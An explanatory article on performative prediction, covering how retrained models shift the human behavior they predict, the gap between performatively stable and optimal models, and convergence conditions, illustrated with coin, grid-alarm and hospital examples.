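# Performative stability when learning systems retrain on the human behavior they induce

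## What happens when a model is retrained on behavior it has changed?

Performative prediction is the field of machine learning theory that studies models that change the data they predict. When a navigation service forecasts a quick route, or a bank forecasts that a borrower will default, people act on the forecast, and their actions enter the records that engineers use to build the next version of the model. Engineers usually respond to shifting data by retraining, which means fitting the model again to recent records, and they tend to expect the data to keep shifting. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), first released in 2020, named and formalized the subject. It gave conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a model that further retraining would leave unchanged.

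The term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" is a sentence that carries out an act, such as "I apologize" (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

### Once round the loop

A hypothetical example illustrates the order of events. In the control room of a regional power grid, a tool scores each incoming alarm by the probability that it indicates a real fault. Engineers built the first version from several years of logs, from when the operators (the people who supervise, correct or back up the automation) opened nearly every alarm and wrote down what they found.

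The engineers then deploy the tool, meaning they put it into use. After some weeks the operators notice that low-scoring alarms rarely turn out to be faults. They open the high-scoring ones first, and on a busy shift they never reach the rest. The log now records many checks and corrections for high-scoring alarms and few for low-scoring ones. A year later the engineers fit a second version to this log. The log contains few faults among the low-scoring alarms, partly because most of those alarms were harmless and partly because nobody opened them. If the engineers count an unopened alarm as harmless, the second version will score such alarms even lower, and the operators will have even less reason to open them.

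A tool that acts on its own, for example by rerouting power, produces a similar loop. Its log records each time an operator overrides it, and operators override it less as they come to trust it. If engineers treat a missing override as approval, they will train the next version on approval that operators never consciously gave.

Most of the theory assumes complete records of what happened after deployment, but a log of checked alarms is incomplete. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies loops in which the outcome is visible only for cases that someone accepted. It shows that retraining on those cases alone can misdirect the process and undermine the guarantee that it settles.

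### The basic terms

A model here is a list of adjustable numbers, written θ. A record z pairs the facts available in advance (the alarm's type, time and location) with the outcome (fault or no fault). The loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly model θ does on record z. A common loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a fault, 0 for no fault). The data distribution, D, describes how often each kind of record occurs. The risk, Risk(θ, D), is the average loss of θ over D. Ordinary machine learning treats D as fixed and looks for the θ with the lowest risk.

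Performative prediction replaces the fixed D with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that people produce in response to each deployed model θ. The map does not specify why people respond, so it covers both operators who come to trust a tool and applicants who adjust their behavior to win a better decision (known as strategic classification). The people who deploy the model generally do not know the map, and without a separate model of people's responses they can learn D(θ) only by deploying θ. In the basic version of the theory, Perdomo and colleagues require that a model produce the same distribution whenever it is deployed, regardless of which models came before it. This assumption is unrealistic for operators, who carry habits and skills from one version of a tool to the next, and later extensions of the theory relax it.

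Retraining, which the papers call repeated risk minimization, takes the data produced under the current model θₜ and finds the model that fits them best:

θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

Here "arg min" means the θ at which the quantity is lowest. The formula assumes unlimited data. In practice, engineers fit each version to a finite log, so it contains some estimation error, and that error changes the behavior they use to fit the next version. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive how the uncertainty accumulates over successive deployments. In their experiments, confidence regions that ignored the uncertainty inherited from earlier versions could miss their target substantially more often than their nominal error rate, even after repeated retraining.

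The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data it induces, so that retraining returns the same model:

θₛ = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(θₛ))

It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

θₒ = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ))

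The last two formulas differ only in the argument of D. The definition of stability keeps the data fixed while the engineers compare candidate models, whereas in the definition of optimality the data change with each candidate, because operators would have reacted differently to each one. Stability is therefore far easier to check, because the engineers can refit the model to the current log and see whether they get the same model back. To check optimality, they would need to know how operators would have behaved under models that nobody has deployed.

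In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) liken stable points to echo chambers, since the data at such a point never contradict the model. The optimal model never has a higher performative risk than a stable one. If nobody reacts to the model, the stable and optimal models are the same. Once people react, the two can differ, as they do even in a coin-flipping example from Perdomo and colleagues.

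### Ordinary drift and generated text

Data also change for reasons unconnected with any model. New wind farms or a hot summer would alter the grid's alarm log whatever tool the operators had. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call such changes exogenous and those caused by a model's deployment endogenous. In their hospital examples, an aging population is an exogenous change, while a triage model that alters when and which patients arrive causes an endogenous one. Retraining after an exogenous change updates the model to match something that would have happened anyway, but after an endogenous change, the retrained model may cause a further change.

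A real log will usually mix the effects of the model's feedback with those of drift in the environment, and separating them is hard. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyzes a simple case in which the average outcome is a fixed signal plus some multiple of the current prediction. If nothing else is changing, three successive versions of the model are enough to calculate that multiple, which measures the strength of the feedback. If the environment also drifts, the same calculation no longer isolates the feedback without further assumptions about the drift.

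Training language models on text that language models wrote is a related case. Doing this repeatedly can degrade their output, for instance by making whole varieties of text disappear, which has led to worries about "model collapse". Hardt recounts that adding fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize the loop. The mathematics overlaps with that of performative prediction. For example, Gao and colleagues apply the same definitions to a router, the component that determines which responses a language-model system samples. The router therefore affects the examples used for its own next update.

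Generated text can go straight into the training set, whereas a control room's records depend on how operators react to the tool's output. The remedy therefore carries over only partly. Last month's log contains fresh, entirely human data, but the operators produced it while working with the current tool.

### Predictions that fulfill or defeat themselves

People's reactions to a prediction can move the outcome toward it or away from it. Fybish and Susnjak's example of a self-fulfilling prediction comes from a model that estimates a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead clinicians to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies. Their example of a self-defeating prediction comes from a model that flags patients likely to return to hospital soon after discharge. A high score prompts follow-up care, and the patient stays well at home.

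Retraining affects the two cases differently. The deaths that followed from high mortality estimates count as correct predictions in the new data, so a refitted model is likely to repeat those estimates. The readmission data include patients who appeared to be at high risk but did not come back. A model fitted to those data without accounting for the follow-up care would score similar patients as safe, and if the hospital then dropped the follow-up, the readmissions could return. Similarly, when a grid operator prevents an overload by rerouting power after a warning, the warning looks like a false alarm in the log.

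The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", defined it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) as an initially false belief that prompts behavior which makes the belief come true. He considered it peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. He also warned that such a prophecy sustains a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof.

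Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, includes this misunderstanding in the definition. At least some of the people involved must mistake an effect of their belief for evidence that it was true all along. He proposes a counterfactual test of whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. For the alarm tool, this would mean testing whether a different score would have led to a different log entry. Engineers generally cannot settle that from the log alone. They would have to vary the scores or find cases where something else had varied them.

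### The idea before machine learning

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible using theory and statistics alone, because any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome.

Two papers from 1954 offered a reply, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them. Suppose the outcome is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the published prediction ŷ, also between 0 and 1, through a response function R(ŷ). The prediction comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. On a graph of R, this happens wherever the curve meets the diagonal on which prediction and outcome are equal. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, so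 at least one prediction will be correct even after it is published.

For example, suppose a candidate's vote share is 0.60 minus 0.20 times the published forecast, because supporters who expect a comfortable win stay at home. A forecast of 60% then produces a result of 48%, while a forecast of 50% is exactly right. Retraining is like rerunning the election and publishing each result as the next forecast. Starting from 60%, the forecasts would move to 48%, 50.4% and 49.92%, approaching the correct figure of 50%.

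The 1954 argument proves that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster would need to know the whole response function, including how far people believe the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) also limits the existence claim, showing that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

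Others doubted that human responses are continuous, and *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some of them concluded the theorem rarely applies. Suppose control-room operators step in whenever the displayed probability of an overload exceeds 50%, and that stepping in cuts the true probability from 90% to 10%. Because the true probability is 90% for any forecast up to 50% and 10% for any higher forecast, no forecast can match it.

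Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoided this problem by letting the forecaster randomize. In the overload case, a forecaster who displays a figure just above or just below 50%, with equal probability, is right on average because overloads then occur half the time. Perdomo proved that such forecasts always exist when predictions affect only the outcomes and the outcomes are bounded, without requiring people's responses to be smooth. He also showed how to compute them efficiently from data.

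The 1954 proofs entered economic theory through John Muth's 1961 work on rational expectations. Machine learning researchers did little work on the problem before Perdomo and colleagues. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain how the machine learning setting differs from the older one. A model makes a separate prediction for each case, whereas the economists had one public forecast, and people's reactions can change the inputs to a prediction as well as the outcome. The model may also be too simple to fit the data perfectly. In the 1954 setting, a correct prediction had no error, so nothing could improve on it. A stable model in machine learning is only the best available fit to the data that result from its use, and another model might have led to data that were easier to fit. The literature has since grown quickly. Fybish and Susnjak's December 2025 review includes 84 works, and the 2026 survey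 by Kehrenberg and colleagues sorts the field by how much the deployer knows about the distribution map.

### Whether the settling point is a good one

If the retraining loop settles, the model's accuracy at that point is weak evidence that the outcome is good. Perdomo proved that a forecast can be performatively stable and match the frequencies of the outcomes it induces, yet have the highest performative risk of all the candidates compared.

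If an event happens with exactly the probability that a forecaster announces, an announcement of 50% is perfectly accurate as a probability, and refitting to the resulting records gives 50% again. But the average squared error is 0.25, the largest that any announcement could produce. Refitting would also reproduce an announcement of 0% or 100%, with no error.

Those last two announcements have the same performative risk, but if the event is a blackout, one is the best thing that could happen to the grid and the other is the worst. A control room therefore has two things to find out about a settled loop. The first is how much higher its model's loss is than the best model's, and the second is whether operators would still catch a fault that the tool misses when its loss is low.

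## How does a stable model differ from the best one?

A deployed model affects its own loss in two ways. It changes what people do, and it predicts what they do. Perdomo and colleagues separate these effects with the decoupled performative risk:

DPR(θ, θ') = the average loss of model θ' on the data that people produce under model θ

This is the same as Risk(θ', D(θ)). While θ is running, engineers can estimate it for any candidate θ' by scoring the candidate on the current log. If the candidate is the deployed model itself, the result is the performative risk, PR(θ). The definitions of the two kinds of model become:

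θₛ = arg min over θ' of DPR(θₛ, θ') (stable)

θₒ = arg min over θ of DPR(θ, θ) (optimal)

Kehrenberg and colleagues draw DPR as a landscape, with the deployed model on one axis, the scored model on the other and the loss as the height. The performative risk is the height along the diagonal, where the two models are the same, and the optimal model is the lowest point on that diagonal. A model is stable if, starting from its point on the diagonal, changing only the scored model cannot lower the loss. Neither property implies the other, and changing only the scored model often lowers the loss from the optimal point.

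### The biased coin

In the example from Perdomo and colleagues, each coin has a mark x, either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is the coins' own bias and ε is the strength of their response to the prediction. The loss is the squared error. The coins stand in for people who respond to predictions.

Let μ and ε both be 0.2. If the model predicts 50% for every coin (θ = 0), the coins marked +1 land heads 70% of the time. Raising the prediction for them by ten percentage points raises their frequency of heads by two. The decoupled risk works out as:

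DPR(θ, θ') = 0.25 − 2θ'(0.2 + 0.2θ) + θ'²

For a given θ, this is lowest at θ' = 0.2 + 0.2θ, so retraining produces that model. Engineers who start with data collected under θ = 0 fit θ = 0.2, which does not account for feedback. Retraining then gives 0.24 and 0.248, and the sequence approaches 0.25. At that point the model correctly predicts that coins marked +1 land heads 75% of the time.

The performative risk is:

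PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ² = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

The loss is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333. It is 0.194 for the model that ignores feedback, 0.1875 for the stable model and 0.1833 for the optimal one, so retraining achieves about three fifths of the possible improvement.

The optimal model has a lower loss than the stable one, even though its predictions are less accurate. It predicts 83.3% for coins that land heads 76.7% of the time. This exaggeration adds 0.0044 to the squared error, but it also makes the coins more lopsided and so easier to predict, which reduces the error by 0.0086.

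### Why retraining misses the remaining gain

The table gives the loss that engineers would calculate for each of the three models from the log of whichever one they had deployed.

| Model deployed | Loss of θ' = 0.2 | Loss of θ' = 0.25 | Loss of θ' = 0.333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2 | 0.1940 | 0.1925 | 0.2011 |
| θ = 0.25 (stable) | 0.1900 | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
| θ = 0.333 (optimal) | 0.1833 | 0.1792 | 0.1833 |

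While the stable model is running, the optimal model appears worse, with a loss of 0.1944 against the stable model's 0.1875, so the current log gives the engineers no reason to deploy it. Its loss would fall to 0.1833 only after they deployed it and the coins responded.

Retraining would also replace the optimal model if the engineers started there. The best fit to the data logged under that model is θ = 0.267, with an apparent loss of 0.1789. Once deployed, the new model has a loss of 0.186, higher than that of the model it replaced. Further retraining leads back to θ = 0.25.

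A stable model can differ from the best one because retraining treats the data as given. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, split the slope of the performative risk into two terms. The first is the change in loss from altering the predictions while the data stay fixed, and the second is the change in loss as the data shift. Retraining stops when the first term is zero and ignores the second. At the coin's stable point the second term is −0.1, so raising θ by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.001. The second term cannot be measured from the log of a single model.

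Hardt and Mendler-Dünner identify two sources of improvement: learning, which means fitting the current data better, and steering, which means moving people toward behavior that is easier to predict. Switching from the stable coin model to the optimal one loses 0.0069 on learning and gains 0.0111 on steering.

An organization can still steer people's behavior without intending to. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that choosing among training methods by how well their models score in use would favor methods that account for how people respond to the predictions. By the same logic, engineers who ran several versions of an alarm tool live and kept the one with the lowest recorded loss would be selecting partly for its effect on operators, even if each version came from ordinary retraining.

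### Accuracy and loss pull apart

Oesterheld and colleagues study forecasters scored by a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, which rewards honest probabilities when forecasts have no influence on events. They prove that if the rule is strict, meaning only the honest forecast earns the top score, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it matches the probabilities it brings about. Optimal forecasts generally don't match the probabilities they bring about. For response functions drawn at random under mild smoothness conditions, an optimal forecast has zero probability of being accurate, leaving aside forecasts that rule out some outcome.

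With squared error, the optimal forecast differs from the true probability by at most the response's steepness multiplied by the forecast's distance from even odds. In the coin example, the optimal model reaches this limit, exaggerating by 0.2 × 0.333, or 6.7 percentage points. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear responses, the optimal forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the stable forecast (measured as straight-line distances between lists of probabilities). These are toy responses, so the figures show only that sizable errors do not require an unusual response function.

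With only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can shrink the error, but the rules that do this are impractical because the penalty for a given error has to be exponentially larger at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

The "best" model is therefore best only at minimizing the chosen loss. An operator deciding which of two overloads to deal with first may be better off with the stable model's accurate 75% than with an exaggerated 83%. Stability guarantees this accuracy only if the model is flexible enough to express the true probabilities.

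### How far apart the two can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within a distance of 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. The sensitivity, ε, is the most the induced data can move per unit change in the model. They measure that movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average shift needed to turn one set of records into another. L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. The curvature, γ, is how sharply the loss rises as a model moves away from the best fit to fixed data.

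The proof compares a penalty with a saving. Let d be the distance between the stable model and the optimal one.

1. On the stable model's data, the stable model has the lowest loss. The curvature makes the optimal model's loss there higher by at least γd²/2.
2. Deploying the optimal model moves the data by at most εd, so its loss can fall by at most Lεd.
3. The fall must be at least as large as the penalty, or the optimal model would have a higher performative risk than the stable one. Hence γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

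For the coin, let θ range from 0 to 0.5, where every prediction is a valid probability. Then L is 1 and γ is 2, so the bound is 0.2, while the actual distance is 0.083. If the response were half as strong (ε = 0.1), the bound would be 0.1 and the distance 0.028. The two models converge as the response weakens, provided that L and γ stay the same, so if people barely react, engineers lose little by retraining and ignoring the reaction.

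A related bound from the same paper limits the stable model's extra loss rather than its distance from the best model. For the coin, the bound is 0.44, which is uninformative because no model in the range has a loss above 0.25. The true difference is only 0.0042. Even a small ε doesn't guarantee that the stable model is close to the best one if the curvature is also small. In a simulated loan market with ε at 0.0001, Miller and colleagues found that methods aimed at the optimum produced noticeably more accurate models than methods aimed at a stable point.

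The bound also covers only what the loss measures. Suppose the loss for an alarm tool is the squared error of its fault probabilities. The stable and optimal tools could be almost identical, and operators could lose the habit of investigating low-scoring alarms under both. The theorem compares the two models but does not establish that either is safe. Because the earth mover's distance is an average, a tiny shift in the data could consist of one alarm in a thousand that operators used to check and now ignore, and that alarm could signal a serious fault.

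### When the stable model is the worst one

The bound also becomes useless if the coins respond strongly enough to the forecast. Suppose they have no bias of their own (μ = 0) and follow the forecast more closely (ε = 0.6). The performative risk becomes 0.25 − 0.2θ², which is highest at θ = 0 and falls as the predictions become more extreme.

Engineers who start at θ = 0.5 predict heads with certainty for coins marked +1 and tails with certainty for the others. These predictions are right 80% of the time, for a loss of 0.2. The best fit to the resulting log is θ = 0.3, with an apparent loss of 0.16. After deployment its loss is 0.232, because the milder forecast makes the coins less predictable. The next version, θ = 0.18, has a loss of 0.2435. Each refit lowers the loss on the current log but raises it after deployment. The sequence converges to θ = 0, the only stable model, which predicts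 50% for every coin and has the highest performative risk in the range. The distance bound here is 0.6, although no two models in the range are more than 0.5 apart.

The performative risk in this case is concave, even though the loss on any fixed dataset is convex. The term −2εθθ' in the decoupled risk causes this. When the deployed model θ is fixed, the term is linear in θ' and doesn't affect the curvature. The performative risk sets θ' = θ, so the term becomes −2εθ². Adding the θ² from the loss gives (1 − 2ε)θ², which is concave when ε exceeds 1/2.

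Miller and colleagues generalize this threshold. Let β be the most that the slope of the loss with respect to the model can change per unit change in the data. They prove that the performative risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β) and the response satisfies a condition they call mixture dominance, as the coins do. The condition requires that, for any two models, the data induced by the model halfway between them be no harder to predict, on average, than an equal mix of the data induced by the two, and likewise for other proportions.

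Retraining is guaranteed to converge for any ε below γ/β, which is twice the previous threshold. For the coins, the two thresholds are 1/2 and 1, so the example with ε = 0.6 falls between them. In this range, retraining always converges, but it can converge to the worst available model. Miller and colleagues also show that, across such problems, the stable model's loss can exceed the best model's by any amount, however strongly curved the loss function is.

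The stable and optimal models can also differ when the performative risk is convex, as in another example from Miller and colleagues, where the prediction affects only the spread of the outcomes. Suppose the outcomes average 10 whatever the model predicts, with a standard deviation of half the prediction. Retraining settles immediately on 10, the correct average. The optimal prediction is 8, because a lower prediction reduces the spread. If the loss is half the squared error, its expected value is 12.5 at the stable prediction and 10 at the optimal one. The stable prediction would be 10 however strongly the spread responded to the prediction.

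### Two equilibria of one game

Game theory offers another way to describe the difference. The engineers are one player, who chooses a model, and the people affected are the other, who choose their behavior. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. A stable model and the behavior it leads to form such an equilibrium, because the model is the best fit to people's current behavior and that behavior is their response to the model.

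In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first, knowing that a follower will react. The leader compares options by their results after the reaction, and the performative optimum is defined the same way. Perdomo and colleagues show that the leader's best choice and the performative optimum match exactly in strategic classification. For example, a bank publishes its credit model, and each applicant then changes their application to get the best result after subtracting the cost of the change. The bank's best choice as leader is the performatively optimal model.

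In the first coin example, treated as a game, the engineers choose θ and the coins choose a tilt, t, their bias toward the marked side. The engineers' best reply to any tilt is θ = t, and the coins' reply to any model is t = 0.2 + 0.2θ. Both conditions hold only when θ = t = 0.25, the Nash equilibrium. As leaders, the engineers would choose θ = 0.333, and the coins would reply with a tilt of 0.267. But 0.333 is not the best reply to 0.267, so the engineers would be tempted to refit. They keep the leader's advantage only if they don't refit, which is impossible under a policy of routine retraining.

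*Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) proves that stable points and Nash equilibria are equivalent in a related setting, where a decision-maker faces constraints that depend on another party's reaction. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) converts two-player games into strategic classification problems whose stable points correspond to approximate Nash equilibria of the original games. A general method for finding stable points would therefore also find these approximate equilibria.

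Papers differ in what they mean by "Nash equilibrium". *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) studies several competing learners whose models jointly shape the data. There, each learner accounts for its own effect on the data at a Nash equilibrium and ignores that effect at a performatively stable equilibrium. With only one learner, this Nash equilibrium would be the performative optimum, whereas in the game between engineers and the people affected, the Nash equilibrium is the stable model. In the paper's simulated ride-share market, the Nash and performatively stable equilibria were distinct, and the Nash equilibrium came somewhat closer to the best result for the learners as a group.

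Although the game also suggests that people choose their behavior deliberately, as the loan applicants do, the distribution map does not require this. Operators may check fewer alarms without ever judging that this serves them best. A stable model is then still the best fit to their behavior, but the operators might not agree that their behavior is a best response to the model. Even when people do choose deliberately, the leader's solution minimizes only the leader's loss. The bank's loss does not include the burden on applicants of adjusting their applications, and an alarm tool's loss would include an operator's extra workload only if engineers added it.

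## When does retraining settle on a stable model?

In the first coin example, retraining produced the models 0, 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching the stable model at 0.25. The gap shrank from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, so each round closed four fifths of the remaining gap. The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which every round closes at least a fixed share of the gap, whatever model the engineers start with.

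### What the theorem assumes

Two of the assumptions concern the loss. It must be smooth, meaning that its slope with respect to the model changes by at most β per unit change in a record or in the model. Engineers use the slope to decide which way to adjust θ, and smoothness ensures that a tiny change in the data doesn't abruptly change that direction. The loss must also be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere, like a bowl, with a curvature of at least γ. Any dataset then has a single best-fitting model, and the slope at a distance d from that model is at least γd.

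The remaining assumption limits how far people's reaction to a model can move the data, to at most ε in earth mover's distance per unit of change in θ. Suppose raising θ by 0.1 changes the logged outcome of two alarms in every hundred from 0 to 1 and affects nothing else. The data have then moved by 0.02, or 0.2 per unit of θ. For the theorem to apply, the same ε must hold for every pair of models, including pairs that nobody has deployed.

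The feedback ratio combines the three constants:

ρ = εβ/γ

If ρ is below 1, exactly one stable model exists and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After t rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most ρᵗ times the initial distance. For the coins, β and γ are both 2, so ρ equals ε, and each round multiplies the distance by 0.2, exactly matching the bound.

Rescaling the model's parameters θ does not change ρ. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) works through the case of doubling the scale of θ. This halves both ε and the relevant β but divides γ by four, so the ratio stays the same.

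### Why each round closes part of the gap

Write G(θ) for the model that engineers get by retraining on the data produced under θ. The proof takes any two models, θ and φ, and compares the results of retraining on each one's data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short version:

1. On θ's data, the average slope of the loss is zero at G(θ), because that model is the best fit. The curvature then makes the slope at G(φ) at least γ times the distance between G(θ) and G(φ).
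2. On φ's data, the slope at G(φ) is zero. The slope in step 1 therefore comes entirely from the difference between the two datasets. That difference is at most ε times the distance between θ and φ, and each unit of it changes the slope by at most β.
3. Combining the two steps gives γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖, where the double bars denote distance. Dividing by γ gives ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖.

If the best fit lies at the edge of the permitted range, the slope there need not be zero, but an inequality replaces the zero-slope condition and gives the same conclusion.

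Retraining therefore brings any two models closer together when ρ is below 1. At most one stable model can exist, because retraining leaves stable models unchanged and so could not bring two of them closer together. A stable model must exist because the changes from successive rounds of retraining shrink at least as fast as ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, so the models approach a limit, and that limit is stable. This result is the Banach fixed-point theorem.

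### How long it takes

Perdomo and colleagues also give a simple formula for the number of rounds. With the natural logarithm, log(100)/(1 − ρ) rounds are enough to reduce a distance of 1 to 0.01. Calculating directly from ρᵗ gives slightly fewer rounds.

| Feedback ratio ρ | Rounds by the formula (approximate) | Rounds until ρᵗ is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 46 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 461 | 459 |

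Engineers who retrained an alarm tool every month would need up to seven months to get close to a stable model at a ratio of 0.5, and up to 38 years at 0.99. The theorem would guarantee convergence in both cases, but at 0.99 the control room would probably replace the tool before it got close.

Slow convergence is also easy to mistake for stability. Engineers might stop when two successive versions are almost identical, but the theorem guarantees only that the newer version's distance from the stable model is at most ρ/(1 − ρ) times the last change. If the last round moved the model by 0.001, the stable model is at most 0.001 away when ρ is 0.5, but could be 0.099 away when ρ is 0.99.

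Outside changes can move the stable model before retraining reaches it. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) analyzes retraining when the data respond to the model and also drift for other reasons. Large outside changes can move the stable model far in a single round. If it moves by 0.01 each round and ρ is 0.9, the deployed model could end up trailing it by as much as 0.1. Hardt shows that when the outside changes repeat, as with the seasons, retraining with squared error and weak enough feedback settles into a repeating cycle of models.

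### What goes wrong without each assumption

The theorem fails if any of its assumptions is missing, and Perdomo and colleagues construct a counterexample for each.

The linear loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y equal to εθ, shows why curvature is needed. If the engineers deploy θ = 0.3, y is positive and the best fit is −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the best fit becomes 1. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1 forever, although θ = 0 is stable. Without curvature, any nonzero y puts the best fit at one end of the range. The same thing therefore happens for every positive ε, so a weak reaction is not enough for convergence.

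Adding a penalty of (γ/2)θ² supplies the missing curvature. The next model is then −(εβ/γ)θ, and the sequence shrinks toward 0 whenever ρ is below 1.

A penalty can also make predictions less accurate. Hardt studies squared error when the average outcome is a fixed signal plus the prediction times a constant multiplier, and adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. He proves that retraining from anywhere other than the fixed point converges exactly when the multiplier's absolute value is below 1 + δ. In one of his examples, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and gives high-scoring videos more prominence. Suppose a video's quality alone would earn one minute of viewing and the multiplier is 0.9. Without a penalty, the prediction approaches 10 minutes, closing a tenth of the gap each round. With δ = 0.8, each round closes half the gap, but the prediction settles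 at 1.11 minutes while people watch for an average of 2 minutes.

Many models in use don't meet the curvature assumption. Even squared error and log loss, the standard losses for linear models, generally lack the required curvature on individual records unless engineers add a penalty (Farina and Perdomo, 2026, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*). *Partially Performative Prediction* relaxes the assumption by requiring curvature only in the average loss. Neural networks usually don't meet either version, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore replaces the assumption about parameters with one about how the data change in response to the model's predictions.

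The counterexample for smoothness uses a loss with a kink, C max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², and again sets y to εθ. Take ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and C = 30. Deploying θ = 2 gives y = 0.2, for which the best fit is θ = −5. Deploying θ = −5 gives y = −0.5, for which the best fit is θ = 2, so retraining alternates between the two values. This happens even though the loss is strongly convex and the reaction is weak, because the best fit sits at the kink, which moves a long way as y changes.

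Retraining can fail to settle when the reaction is too strong. The counterexample uses squared error and an outcome of 1 + εθ, so ρ equals ε. At ε = 0.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching the stable model at 2. At ε = 1, it gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable model exists. At ε = 1.5, a stable model exists at −2, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.5 and 4.75, moving further from it each time.

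Retraining on a self-defeating prediction fails differently. If the outcome is 1 − 1.5θ, the stable model is 0.4, but retraining from 0 gives 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.625. The swings grow because each retraining overshoots 0.4 and lands 1.5 times as far away on the other side.

These examples show that the guarantee cannot extend to a ratio of 1 or more, although retraining can still converge in some cases. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that a stable model exists for any finite ε if the loss is continuous and convex and θ stays within a bounded range, but retraining may never reach that model.

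### When people react to a cutoff

A cutoff can rule out a stable model altogether. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single prediction θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is squared error. Everyone's behavior produces an outcome of 1 when the prediction is below 1/2 and an outcome of 0 when it is 1/2 or more. Engineers who deploy 0 see only outcomes of 1, so they retrain to 1. They then see only outcomes of 0 and retrain to 0.

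Each version has a loss of 0 on the current log and then a loss of 1, the highest possible, after deployment. The performatively optimal prediction is 1/2, with a loss of 0.25. No stable prediction exists, because 0 and 1 are the only possible best fits and each produces the other's data. The reaction also has no finite ε, since moving the prediction from just below 1/2 to 1/2 changes every outcome.

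Such jumps are plausible wherever people use a score to decide whether to act. Farina and Perdomo give the example of public schools that assign extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. They cite evidence from Wisconsin that the likelihood of graduation jumps at the cutoff.

The operators described earlier step in whenever the displayed probability of an overload exceeds 50%, so retraining would alternate between forecasts of 90% and 10%. Differences in the operators' cutoffs could make the reaction more gradual. If the cutoffs were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the overload probability would fall by 0.8 points for each point added to the forecast, and retraining would converge to 50%. If they were spread evenly between 40% and 60%, it would fall by 4 points for each point added within that range, and retraining from 30% would again alternate between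 90% and 10%. Requiring every operator to act at the same threshold therefore makes convergence less likely, even if it is good practice for other reasons.

Retraining on all past data would dampen the swings in the example with outcomes of 0 and 1. If the first prediction were 0, the next ones would be 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, approaching the optimal 1/2. The outcomes would keep switching because the predictions keep falling on both sides of the cutoff. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* finds more generally that reusing data from earlier deployments lets retraining converge for a broader class of problems.

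### Small steps instead of full retraining

Engineers don't have to refit the model completely each time. They can make one small adjustment in the direction that reduces the loss on current data, deploy the result and repeat. This is repeated gradient descent:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (average slope of the loss at θₜ on D(θₜ))

The step size, η, controls how far the model moves. In the first coin example, starting from 0 with a step size of 0.25 gives 0.1, 0.16 and 0.196. The sequence approaches the same stable model, 0.25, but more slowly, because each round leaves 60% of the gap, compared with 20% for full retraining.

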